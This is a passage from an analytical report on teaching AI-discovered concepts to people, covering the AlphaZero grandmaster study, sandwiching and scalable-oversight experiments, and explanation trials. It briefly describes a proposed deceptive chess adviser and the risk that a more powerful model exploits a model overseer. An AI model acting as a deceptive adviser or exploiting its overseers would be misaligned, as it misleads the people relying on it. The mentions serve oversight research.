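# Testing AI-to-Human Concept Teaching Where Answers Can Be Checked Before Relying on It Elsewhere

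## Why test concept teaching where answers can be checked

Concept teaching means extracting a concept from an AI system and teaching it to people who did not have it. Researchers became interested in it after programs such as AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against themselves, without studying human games. Such programs may rely on ideas that no person has. People who learned those ideas might play better chess and get better at judging the recommendations of a system stronger than they are. Better judgment would matter outside games too, because AI systems may come to propose plans in business or government that nobody involved can properly evaluate.

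This report uses the fairly strict definition of a concept that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) give in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, where a concept is a "unit of knowledge". They define knowledge as information that someone can use to solve a task, and a unit as concise, with nothing irrelevant in it. In their example, a person who understands what a beak is can use the idea to identify birds. They test whether something is a concept by passing it to another agent, human or machine, and checking whether it helps that agent with a task. By this test, someone who can repeat an explanation of beaks but still cannot identify a bird has not learned the concept.

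### Approving a plan that one cannot follow

An official may have to approve a plan from an AI system that plans better than she does. She cannot work out the plan's consequences herself, so she asks for a summary. A summary works well if she already understands the ideas the plan rests on, but it will not teach her the ones she lacks.

Been Kim, one of the AlphaZero researchers, illustrates the difficulty in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* with the Korean word *jeong*. She describes it as more than liking and less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow, but says a listener would need to know a lot about Korean culture to really understand it. Even if that description is accurate, a listener could not confidently say from it whether two particular neighbours have *jeong* for each other. Kim expects the gap between people and machines to be wider, because they do not share even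 basics such as having families or wanting to survive.

One response is concept teaching, in which the official learns the missing idea before judging the plan. Suppose a chess engine advises a club player to give up a rook for a bishop in a quiet position, and the summary reads "long-term pressure". The player can't tell whether the advice is good. A researcher then finds that the engine makes this trade when the opponent can no longer defend squares of one colour. The researcher picks a dozen positions with this pattern and a dozen similar ones without it, and explains the difference to the player. The player is then tested on held-out cases, which are positions not shown during teaching. Other players serve as a self-learning control by studying the same examples without the AI's explanation. A strong engine can grade every answer the same afternoon, and if the taught players do better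 on the held-out cases, the explanation helped.

The teaching process being tested consists of finding the concept, selecting it, teaching it, and scoring what people learned.

In a policy example, also invented, an AI system advises a finance ministry to extend deposit insurance to large banks first and small ones last, on the grounds that depositors watch which banks remain uncovered more closely than they watch the size of the guarantee. Officials study past cases, learn this idea and find that the plan makes sense to them, but they can't easily check whether the idea is true. The reform will take years, there is only one country and one attempt, and if no bank run follows, that may be luck. When the ministry decides, it has only a proxy measure, a stand-in for the outcome, such as the officials' own rating of how good the explanation looks, and a wrong explanation can get an excellent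 rating.

### Grounded and ungrounded domains

A domain is grounded if people can check answers against an outcome or a reliable reference, and ungrounded if no such check is available when someone has to make the judgment. Chess is the standard example of a grounded domain, and most policy is ungrounded, but the difference is one of degree.

Outcomes can be noisy. A poker player can make the right call and lose the hand, so a coach needs thousands of hands to grade a player. Outcomes can also arrive late. The effects of a pension reform may show up after the minister has retired, too late to help the minister. Historians may eventually be able to grade the reform, so researchers can use old decisions as test material. The hardest problem is disagreement over what counts as success, which more data will not settle. Two people can accept every figure about a school reform and still dispute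 whether it worked, because one cares about average scores and the other about the weakest pupils.

Even in chess, answers can't be checked perfectly. Nobody has solved the game, so in most positions the "right" move is the one a much stronger program rates highest. That rating is a very good reference, but it isn't an observed outcome. Some policy questions, meanwhile, can be checked. A forecast of next year's unemployment can be compared with the actual figure, whatever people think of the tax change behind it.

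### The argument, step by step

The case for testing in chess and trusting the results in policy runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems will propose plans in ungrounded domains that rest on concepts people lack.
2. A person who has learned those concepts can judge such a plan better than a person who has only read a summary of it.
3. In an ungrounded domain, nobody can check at the time whether the teaching conveyed a useful concept or merely a convincing one.
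4. In a grounded domain, researchers can check. They can run the teaching process without using the answers, then reveal the answers to score it.
5. When researchers do this, the process works: learners beat comparable people who studied the same examples alone.
6. A process that worked where people could check it will also work where they cannot.
7. So people may place some trust in the judgments they make with concepts that this process has taught them in ungrounded domains.

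The procedure in step 4 is a withheld-answer test, and the inference in step 6 is the extrapolation of trust. Step 5 is an empirical claim that experiments can support or refute. People want to extrapolate trust to questions where they lack answers, so they cannot confirm the extrapolation directly, and there are serious objections to it. Step 2 is also an assumption, though it is easy to overlook. An official who half understands a new idea may judge worse than one who knows she does not understand it at all.

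Three different things might carry over from chess. The first is the concept. An idea about accepting a loss now for lasting pressure could conceivably apply to a trade negotiation. The second is the learner's improved skill, if the chess player became a better strategist generally. Psychologists call this transfer of learning, which means using what was learned on one task to do better on a different one. The third is confidence in the teaching process, which might extend to new concepts and different learners.

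The argument for testing concept teaching where answers can be checked requires only that confidence in the teaching method carry over to other fields, so chess skill need not help anyone set economic policy. Similarly, a laboratory checks a thermometer in ice water and boiling water, whose temperatures are known, to have a reason to trust its reading of a liquid whose temperature is unknown.

The comparison makes the strategy look somewhat stronger than it is. A thermometer measures the same quantity in every liquid, but it is much less obvious that "teaching a concept" is the same activity in chess and in banking regulation. The ministry also cannot score its officials against the truth, so part of the process is unavailable there. Researchers therefore need to validate a version that doesn't use the answers for any choice, including which concepts are worth teaching. If they use the answer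 key to discard bad concepts before the lesson starts, a good result in chess is only weak evidence that the process will work in policy.

### Proposals to start with games

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, proposed a version of this strategy in a short forum post in *ozziegooen's Shortform*. The post discusses how well GPT-4 plays chess, so it was written after that model's release in March 2023. Gooen wanted AI systems that explain to people how to think about strategy rather than give them instructions. He proposed a benchmark in which GPT-4 would write prompts, in language a human could follow, to help the much weaker GPT-2 play chess as well as possible. Later versions would use a simplified form of the strategy game Civilization, and some experiments would measure how much a given help text improved people's moves.

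Gooen made two good suggestions, a heavy penalty for prompts that humans cannot understand and a cap on the amount of advice, for instance 100 bits. Without a cap, a teacher could list the best move for every position, and the pupil would score well without learning anything general. Civilization is also a sensible next step, since it still has a winner, but only after a long game in which it is hard to tell which decision mattered.

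Gooen covered the step from games to real life in one sentence. He imagined that if AI systems gave strong and robust strategic advice in test cases, people could use some of it for real decisions, perhaps especially those about AI safety. He gave no argument that robustness in chess would carry over to such decisions, and he acknowledged that he had no experience with AI experiments. Using GPT-2 as the pupil leaves another gap, because text that helps a small language model may not help a person.

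In February 2025 Gooen published a longer post on AI systems as strategic thinkers, and a reader objected that people would struggle to test such systems well enough to trust them. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult, but he suggested prediction markets as one fairly good test and said people should be about equally suspicious of most human experts. That is a fair argument against holding AI to a higher standard than experts, but it doesn't make the AI's advice any easier to check.

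Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) had already proposed using chess to gain experience with advisers far stronger than the person they advise, before more general systems arrive. They suggested building two kinds of chess adviser, one designed to help the player win and one designed to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player would not know which was which. This is a harsher test than Gooen's because the teacher may be deceptive.

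Schut and colleagues, who went on to teach AlphaZero's concepts to four grandmasters, had more practical reasons for choosing chess. People have studied chess for a long time, so there is a well-explored body of human knowledge to compare against. The truth is also much easier to establish in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine. Finally, the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results, measures the strength of both humans and machines.

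Kim's talk gives similar reasons in the form of three sceptical questions: how anyone would know that a machine is superhuman if it is beyond us, who the pupils should be when good doctors disagree among themselves, and how anyone would verify that the pupils had learned something. In chess, wins and ratings show that a machine is superhuman, tournaments identify the best living players, and a researcher can test what those players have learned by showing them a new position and asking for a move. For a ministry, all three questions are open. Chess is a good place to find out whether concept teaching is possible at all, but policy lacks the features that make chess suitable for this test.

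### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers had a related practice before anyone tried to teach grandmasters. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed working with models whose knowledge of a subject already exceeds some people's, such as a language model trained on more medical text than any layperson has read. In "sandwiching", the model's knowledge of the task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts grade the result. In the comments on the post, Cotra endorsed a strict condition that keeps experts and their data entirely out of the training. This is close to a withheld-answer test in which the experts serve as the answer key.

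One commenter there doubted it would go well, and compared the setup to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract. The owner knows what she wants and the lawyer knows the law. The commenter wrote that people have had centuries to perfect this arrangement, yet an owner who is also a legal expert would still usually get a much better contract.

Cotra considered AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing relative of AlphaZero, but set it aside because winning and losing already provide a precise training signal. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, like giving health advice, where no such signal exists, because she was asking how to get a model to do its best for people and Go was too easy for that purpose. An experiment on whether a human pupil has learned anything does need a precise signal. Her objection should still worry anyone who wants to go from chess to policy, because a policy adviser's ideas will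 not have been tested, as AlphaZero's were, in millions of games with a definite result.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other set came from QuALITY and covered short stories of about 5,000 words, which participants couldn't read properly in the five minutes they had. The percentages of correct answers were as follows:

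| | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, pooled by weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model did better than either alone by a good margin, but worse than experts. The study was small. Each figure for people is based on four participants and 100 questions, after the researchers dropped one participant per task for doing too well unaided.

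With the model's help, average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. When the pooled answer reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Anyone running the same procedure on questions without an answer key would have seen the 99% confidence but had no way to measure the accuracy. This is probably the best argument for testing first in domains where answers can be checked, whether or not the results extrapolate to other domains.

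Bowman and colleagues describe a long-term goal close to the extrapolation of trust. They want techniques that non-experts can apply correctly "on the first attempt", without feedback from experts, across many tasks and with ever more capable models. Success would suggest, "at least in some important ways", that the techniques could handle superhuman systems. Their experiment was much easier. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which a ministry would not, and so could discover which ways of questioning the model worked. The researchers name this feedback as a limitation and say they expected to let participants in later work practise on a different task from the one they were scored on, which would test a small part of the extrapolation.

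Sandwiching also differs from concept teaching. Bowman's participants could use the model while they answered. They did the unaided questions afterwards, with no test beforehand, so the results cannot show whether anyone had learned anything from the model. A concept-teaching study has to test the pupil without access to the teacher.

Some later work has moved further from human pupils. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists two methods that researchers have assessed in the sandwiching style: weak-to-strong generalization, where a smaller model's imperfect labels train a larger one, and model-written evaluations, where a language model supplies the evaluations instead of people. Both put a model in the human overseer's place, which makes experiments cheaper but provides very little evidence about what people can learn. A review, *Foundational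 Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), warns that a model standing in for the overseer may have hidden biases or be exploited by a more powerful model. It adds that verifying an oversight method with human overseers is also difficult because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for it.

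## The AlphaZero study with four chess grandmasters

Schut and colleagues taught four chess grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. They released a preprint in October 2023. The journal version, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, came out in *PNAS* in March 2025 with more detail on the scores and more caution about what they mean.

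The study includes every part of the teaching process, but most of the technical work went into finding and selecting the concepts. The human test was short and is the weaker half of the study.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who stands better. The search uses those numbers to explore continuations, spending more effort on the promising ones. It ends with one preferred line of play and many lines that looked worse.

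In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen back to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues assume that there is a reason behind a choice like this and that it is reflected in the network's activity, so some pattern of activity should be stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected ones.

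To look for the pattern, they record activations, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a position. In layer 19, one of the two layers they searched, the list has 16,384 entries. Call the list z⁺ for a position in the chosen line and z⁻ for the position at the same depth in a rejected line. A concept is then a vector v with one weight for each entry. Multiplying every entry by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, written v·z. The method solves this problem:

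minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every depth of the line

The constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as the rejected one after each move. ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimizing it pushes most weights to zero, which is how the researchers implemented their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

For example, suppose a layer has only three entries, and the chosen line gives (3, 1, 4) while the rejected line gives (1, 2, 4). The last entry is the same in both, so it can't help separate them. A weight of 0.5 on the first entry gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which separates the lines by one point with an L1 norm of 0.5. Getting the same separation from the second entry would take a weight of −1, with a norm of 1. The method therefore keeps the first entry and ignores the others. In the formula as written, a vector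 of zeros satisfies every constraint with a norm of zero, so a working version has to exclude it somehow, as the one-point margin does here.

A huge number of vectors would fit a single pair of lines by accident, so Schut and colleagues also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off one move later, two moves later and so on. When a plan works by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. They drop pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

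They also tried to start from positions likely to involve advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61% in a match, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. An idea behind such a disagreement probably emerged late in training.

The researchers chose to search layers 19 and 23 after comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They fed 17,184 positions through the network and counted the independent directions the activations covered, a quantity called the rank. In layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, and in layer 23 it was 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero's play contains something that human play does not. But the differences are only about 5% and 3%, and an extra direction in the activations isn't necessarily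 a useful chess idea. It could reflect a type of position that people rarely reach. The researchers found that the raw positions were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The result is a list of weights with no name or description. To show it to anyone, the researchers look for other positions in which the same weights separate AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes and use each one as a puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

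### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the vectors are no use for teaching, because some represent ideas that every strong player knows and others fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The teachability filter checks whether a weaker network can learn the concept from the prototypes. The student is an earlier training snapshot of AlphaZero, chosen because it picks the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It can play chess but apparently lacks the concept. The researchers randomly split the prototypes into two sets, train the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on one, and count how often the student and teacher choose the same move on the other.

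Any lesson from a stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained a comparison student to imitate AlphaZero's play, but on random positions from its games. The students taught with prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they performed as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary training.

The students taught with prototypes also did better than the comparison students on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. The prototypes may be richer lessons than an average position. A higher score on a concept's positions therefore does not prove that the student learned that concept.

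The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues report this figure in the same sentence as the rule for choosing the student, so it is hard to tell how many concepts failed because the student could not learn them and how many because the chosen student already knew them or was otherwise unsuitable.

The novelty filter tests whether AlphaZero's games describe a concept better than human games do. The researchers extracted the main directions in the activations for each set of games, then tried to rebuild the concept's vector from a limited number of those directions. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's. A concept passes only if its score is positive however many directions are allowed. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the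 teachability filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

The word "novel" somewhat overstates what this measures, because the filter compares records of games, which don't show ideas that a grandmaster considered and rejected. The four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before seeing any of its solutions, so they either knew some of the concepts or could reach some of the moves in another way. But their comments do suggest that they found much of the material unusual, as they called moves "something new" and "not natural".

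### The test with the grandmasters

The test had three phases. Each grandmaster received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. Schut and colleagues write in the preprint's appendix that the phases took two hours, one hour and two hours, and that the grandmasters did them at home.

1. The player solved 12 or 16 puzzles and wrote down his or her reasoning.
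2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. The player solved 12 or 16 new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

The teaching therefore consisted of about an hour of looking at lines of play, or roughly four to five minutes per puzzle. The researchers deliberately gave the players no explanation in words, because a generated explanation can be wrong. The players also weren't told which puzzles belonged to the same concept, so they had to notice for themselves what four positions had in common when these were mixed with positions illustrating other concepts. Chess coaches use themed puzzles in a similar way, but their pupils usually know the theme.

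The players' scores were as follows:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) or 7 of 15 (47%) | 6 or 9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) or 24 of 51 (47%) | 21 or 22 |

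The fourth player has two entries because the published scores are inconsistent. The preprint gives only percentages, and its 44% corresponds to 7 of 16. The journal's table has 7 of 15 but still lists a gain of 6 points, which fits 16. Schut and colleagues did not report the four-player totals in the bottom row or the ranges and probabilities below, which are calculated from the published scores.

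### How uncertain the gain is

All four players improved, and together they solved 11 more puzzles than before. Five of those 11 came from the player who had started at zero.

All four players improved, but with so few people this is weak evidence that the teaching worked. If teaching did nothing and each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. The average gain per player is about 22 points. The usual 95% confidence interval for that average includes zero if the fourth player's last round had 16 puzzles (−1 to 46), but not if it had 15 (1 to 45).

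Counting puzzles instead of people makes the result look more certain. If all the answers were independent, the interval for the gain would be about 4 to 40 points, but they are not, because each grandmaster answered a dozen or more and the puzzles are grouped by concept.

Schut and colleagues prefer to count concepts. They tested 13, and players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which the researchers call statistically significant. The standard error measures how far the average might be off by chance, and 0.12 looks too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11, the usual formula gives at least 0.32. The researchers may have used another method. With a standard error of 0.32, the interval for the average gain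 is about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles per concept, which excludes zero but means the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. Later in the article, they write that a larger study "is important to draw statistical conclusions", which seems a better description of the result than calling it statistically significant.

Differences in puzzle difficulty add to the uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned each concept's puzzles to the first or last round, which is fair on average, but with only four puzzles per round, one round can still be harder by chance. Suppose a player could have solved exactly two of a concept's eight puzzles from the start. A random split would put both in the last round about 21% of the time, and his score would rise from zero to two out of four even if he had learned nothing.

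Researchers usually deal with this by giving half the participants the two sets in the opposite order. That was not possible here because every grandmaster had different concepts. Schut and colleagues wanted to try as many concepts as they could, as nobody knew beforehand which ones people could learn. That was a reasonable choice for a first study, but it means no two players answered the same question.

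### One concept that a player learned and one that a player did not

Schut and colleagues give the most detail about the concept on which the score rose from none of four before teaching to two of four after it. They summarize it as White making a quiet move to improve a piece's position and preparing an unusual long-term sacrifice.

In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5 first. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed, and the bishop then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which by the usual count means trading nine points of material for six. White is better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

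In another puzzle for the concept, AlphaZero moves the queen to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn on b4, close to its own king, where players normally avoid opening lines. The grandmaster missed this idea too, but explained it well after seeing the solution, pointing out that the queen move also stops a black knight and protects a pawn.

Both of these puzzles feature a modest preparatory move and a sacrifice, but so do many good plans in chess, and Schut and colleagues admit that the exact commonality is not immediately clear. Their graph of how the concept relates to known ones links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links are plausible but far too general to use as a lesson. After the teaching, the player found AlphaZero's move in two of four new positions, which meets the study's definition of learning a concept, although nobody, including the researchers, can yet state what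 that concept is.

The preprint also gives an example of a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn move to g4 in one puzzle but missed its pawn move to a4 in another for the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest overthinking as a possible reason, since a player who expects a deep solution may reject a simpler one. This is plausible, but if overthinking can lower a score, something other than the concept can also raise it, such as a change in the kind of move the player expects.

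### Other explanations for the improvement

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players could have raised their scores by learning to distrust natural moves, without grasping the individual concepts. By the last round, a player had seen a dozen or more positions in which the natural move was often wrong and a strange one was right. The researchers argue that top players look for hidden ideas all the time and so should be harder to influence in this way than weaker players. This is a fair point, but the players missed three quarters of the solutions in the first round, so a hint about where to look could still have helped them a lot.

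The study compared the student networks with others taught on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters, and one would have helped a lot. One group of players could have studied AlphaZero's lines in surprising positions unrelated to the tested concepts. If that group had improved just as much, expectation would explain the gain. Another group could have controlled for self-learning by spending the same hour on the same puzzles without AlphaZero's lines. Without such groups, the study shows that players did better after the lesson, but not that the lesson caused the improvement.

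Even if the lesson had a real effect, the grandmasters might not have learned new concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, uses the bishop puzzle to argue that strong players often know an idea and see it on the board, but reject it because they miss one critical move several steps later. On this view, the grandmasters missed the bishop move because they calculate less well than AlphaZero. Provoking a pawn to h6 is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues agree, and the surprise in this position is that the queen sacrifice at the end works. The objection seems strong for this puzzle, but it is harder to apply to the slow regrouping plans, where no single move is decisive.

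A different kind of test could separate the two. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a paper that proposes learning about AI systems through conversation with them, suggests checking whether a person understands a machine concept by asking whether it is present in new examples. In the paper's illustration, which uses a superhuman chess concept, the learner predicts whether the concept applies to a new board, and the researcher compares the prediction with the machine's own value. A grandmaster who could do this would have learned to recognise the concept, however well he calculates. The concept still might not help him in games, so it would make sense to run this test alongside the puzzles.

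### What counted as a correct answer

An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. According to the preprint, a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as incorrect. That rule stops lucky guesses from raising the score, but it requires a person to judge what the player meant.

Agreement with AlphaZero is a good standard for chess, since AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, but it is not quite the same as playing well. A player who finds a different move of nearly equal value gets no credit, nor does one whose second attempt is a much smaller mistake than his first. Using another strong engine to estimate how much each move improves or damages the position would have given credit in both cases.

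The study also relies on AlphaZero for nearly every role. Its search supplies the concepts, its agreement with the student determines which concepts are teachable, and its moves are the answer key for the grandmasters. If AlphaZero had a quirk that did not help it win games, a player who learned that quirk would still score well. This is a minor worry in chess, because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning. But if officials learned to agree with an adviser that had no such record, they would have shown only that they agree with it.

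Schut and colleagues also did not retest the players weeks after the last round or look at their results in games. Players solving a puzzle know that there is something to find, which they are not told during a game. The study therefore doesn't show whether the players would remember a new concept on the right occasion, which is a large part of what a chess player would want from learning it.

### Changes in the journal version

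The *PNAS* article presents the numbers more candidly than the preprint. It gives counts of solved puzzles instead of percentages, lists the raised expectation of strange moves as a possible cause of the gain, and calls the result a "proof of concept". In the abstract, Schut and colleagues describe the human part as "a preliminary human study". However, the main text no longer includes the example of the concept that a player failed to learn, so the only concept it shows in detail is the successful one. The scores are the same in both versions, apart from the one missing puzzle.

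Other researchers can repeat only part of the work, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private. The article includes all the prototypes used in the human test, so someone could give the same puzzles to more strong players, with a comparison group and with the sets in both orders. This would be much cheaper than the original study. Researchers could also try the extraction method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

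As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication with human players. Follow-up work has mostly studied chess networks and explanations, without human learners.

### Later research on chess networks

The study relies on AlphaZero's late layers, which raises the question of how close those layers are to human ideas. An encouraging earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), showed that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game.

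In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied where in a network such concepts are represented. They adapted the sparse-vector method from the AlphaZero study to a different program, an 18-layer network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They took positions that experts had labelled with six familiar concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge), and tested how well a layer's activations separate positions that have a concept from those that don't.

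In the early layers, the sparse vectors were right about 80 to 85% of the time for well-defined concepts. By layer 15, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65% (guessing would give 50%). Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's processing becomes more alien as it gets closer to choosing a move.

This fits the AlphaZero study reasonably well. Schut and colleagues found their concepts in the last part of the network and had trouble describing them. If late layers are generally organised around something other than human ideas, explanations in familiar terms will tend to miss what matters there, and examples may teach better. Late layers also seem to matter for playing strength. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that, in a network trained to imitate people, deeper layers become involved when it plays at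 a higher skill level.

But the measurements don't fully support the word "alien". A low score means that these methods could not find a human concept in a layer. The concept may be there in a form they miss, or the network may have finished using it in earlier layers, before it selects a move. Even when a human concept does fade, a useful non-human one may not have replaced it. To show that one had, researchers would have to extract the replacement and test whether it helps someone play, which Schut and colleagues attempted.

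Lomasov and colleagues also tested their vectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces so that memorised openings are useless. They built a set of 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Vectors trained on ordinary chess carried over to the variant but were less accurate. Accuracy fell from 84% to 72% for knight outposts and from 77% to 73% for control of the centre. The abstract gives a drop of 10 to 20% across all methods, but most of the drops in the paper's results are under 10 percentage points and none is above 12. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the grandmasters, whose new puzzles all came from the same source as the ones they had studied.

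*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) returns to explanations in words, which the AlphaZero study avoided. It scores an explanation of a chess move by whether the motifs mentioned generalise to new positions. Current language models do surprisingly badly on this measure, and they tend to describe what is visible on the board rather than an idea that would apply elsewhere. The paper's method, BinProp, compares two continuations and looks for properties that occur in only one, much as Schut and colleagues compared chosen and rejected lines. It produces an explanation in ordinary language, needs no extra training, and nearly triples the models' average score. It also finds useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

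A motif that generalises is a better candidate for a lesson than one that fits a single position, and an automatic score makes it easy to compare thousands of candidates. The score is still a proxy, since it measures the quality of the explanation and not what a pupil learns. A natural next experiment would combine the two approaches by showing players the grandmaster's four positions, with the motif named in words for one group, and testing whether that group does better on new puzzles than players who get only the moves.

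## Experiments comparing AI explanations with learning alone

The grandmaster study had no group that learned alone for comparison, but a small field of research called ultra-strong machine learning includes that comparison in its definition of success. The term goes back to a 1988 paper by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence.

Michie graded learning programs by what people gain from them. A weak learner gets better at its own task as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in symbols that people can read. An ultra-strong learner also helps its readers do better on new cases of the task. Later researchers tightened this requirement so that readers must do better than people who learned from the examples alone.

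### What an explanation adds to the examples

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, set out the measure used in this field. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups. One group, the self-learning control, briefly studies some examples of a task. The other group briefly studies what the machine produced from those examples. The researchers then take the material away and test everyone on new cases. The effect of the explanation is

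E_ex = τ_ex − τ_h

where τ_ex is the mean score of the people taught by the machine and τ_h is the mean score of the people who studied the examples alone. A machine can count as ultra-strong only if E_ex is above zero and a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. If E_ex is negative, the explanation did harm.

Suppose two groups of 40 people each average 0.45 on a test scored from 0 to 1 before they study anything. After studying, the taught group averages 0.70 and the control group averages 0.62, so E_ex is 0.08. Without a control group, researchers would report that the taught group gained 0.25 and would probably credit the explanation with all of it, although people gained 0.17 just from looking at examples.

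Even the 0.08 might be due to chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% confidence interval for E_ex is about −0.03 to 0.19. With 160 people in each group, it would be about 0.03 to 0.13. These experiments need many participants because explanations tend to add little to what people can work out for themselves.

Several trials before 2025 found a positive effect. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues reported the first in 2018, on a task about relations between things. They used inductive logic programming, a method that learns explicit logical rules from examples, and participants read the rules it had learned. In 2021 a team that included Ai, Muggleton and Schmid taught people a winning strategy for the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a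 whole island or three territories with the same resource. In 2023 the same researchers used a sequence of explanations to help people rediscover merge sort, a method for putting a list in order.

The explanations did not always help. Ai and colleagues summarise earlier work as showing that an explanation is counterproductive when understanding it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. This could happen in the Island Game. A player who holds two territories with the same resource can easily see that a third would win, and reading a paragraph on how to spot that move could take longer than finding it. A plan that creates two threats at once is much harder to discover, so an explanation can help more with that.

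In the 2021 and 2023 trials, experts wrote the explanations, or templates for them, by hand. This takes a lot of work for every new task. It also assumes that an expert already understands what the machine has learned, so someone or something else would have to write the lessons for concepts that people lack.

### Teaching people to find faults

The 2025 trial tested whether language models could write the explanations. Participants learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit made of batteries, gates and light bulbs. Exactly one gate is broken, so a bulb that should be on is off. Participants can connect an extra power source at a labelled point. If the bulb comes on, the fault lies before that point; otherwise it lies elsewhere. Participants have to choose a first test that lets them find the fault in as few tests as possible.

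The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the suspects most evenly. The researchers scored each choice by its expected information gain, which depends on p, the share of suspects in the smaller of the two groups:

gain = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspect gates, a test that splits them four and four gains 1 bit of information. A two-six split gains 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split gains 0.54. Because some circuits offer no even split, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1. This scale is sensible but generous. A person who always isolates a single gate out of eight scores more than half marks without understanding the strategy, which leaves less room for an explanation to improve the score.

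A program called Hopper learned the strategy as five short logic programs, each from a single circuit. Two language models trained on computer code described the programs in plain English, and a third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, combined their descriptions into a lesson. Three models scored the candidate lessons. For each part of the course, the researchers read the top-scoring quarter and chose one lesson, putting technical correctness ahead of the score.

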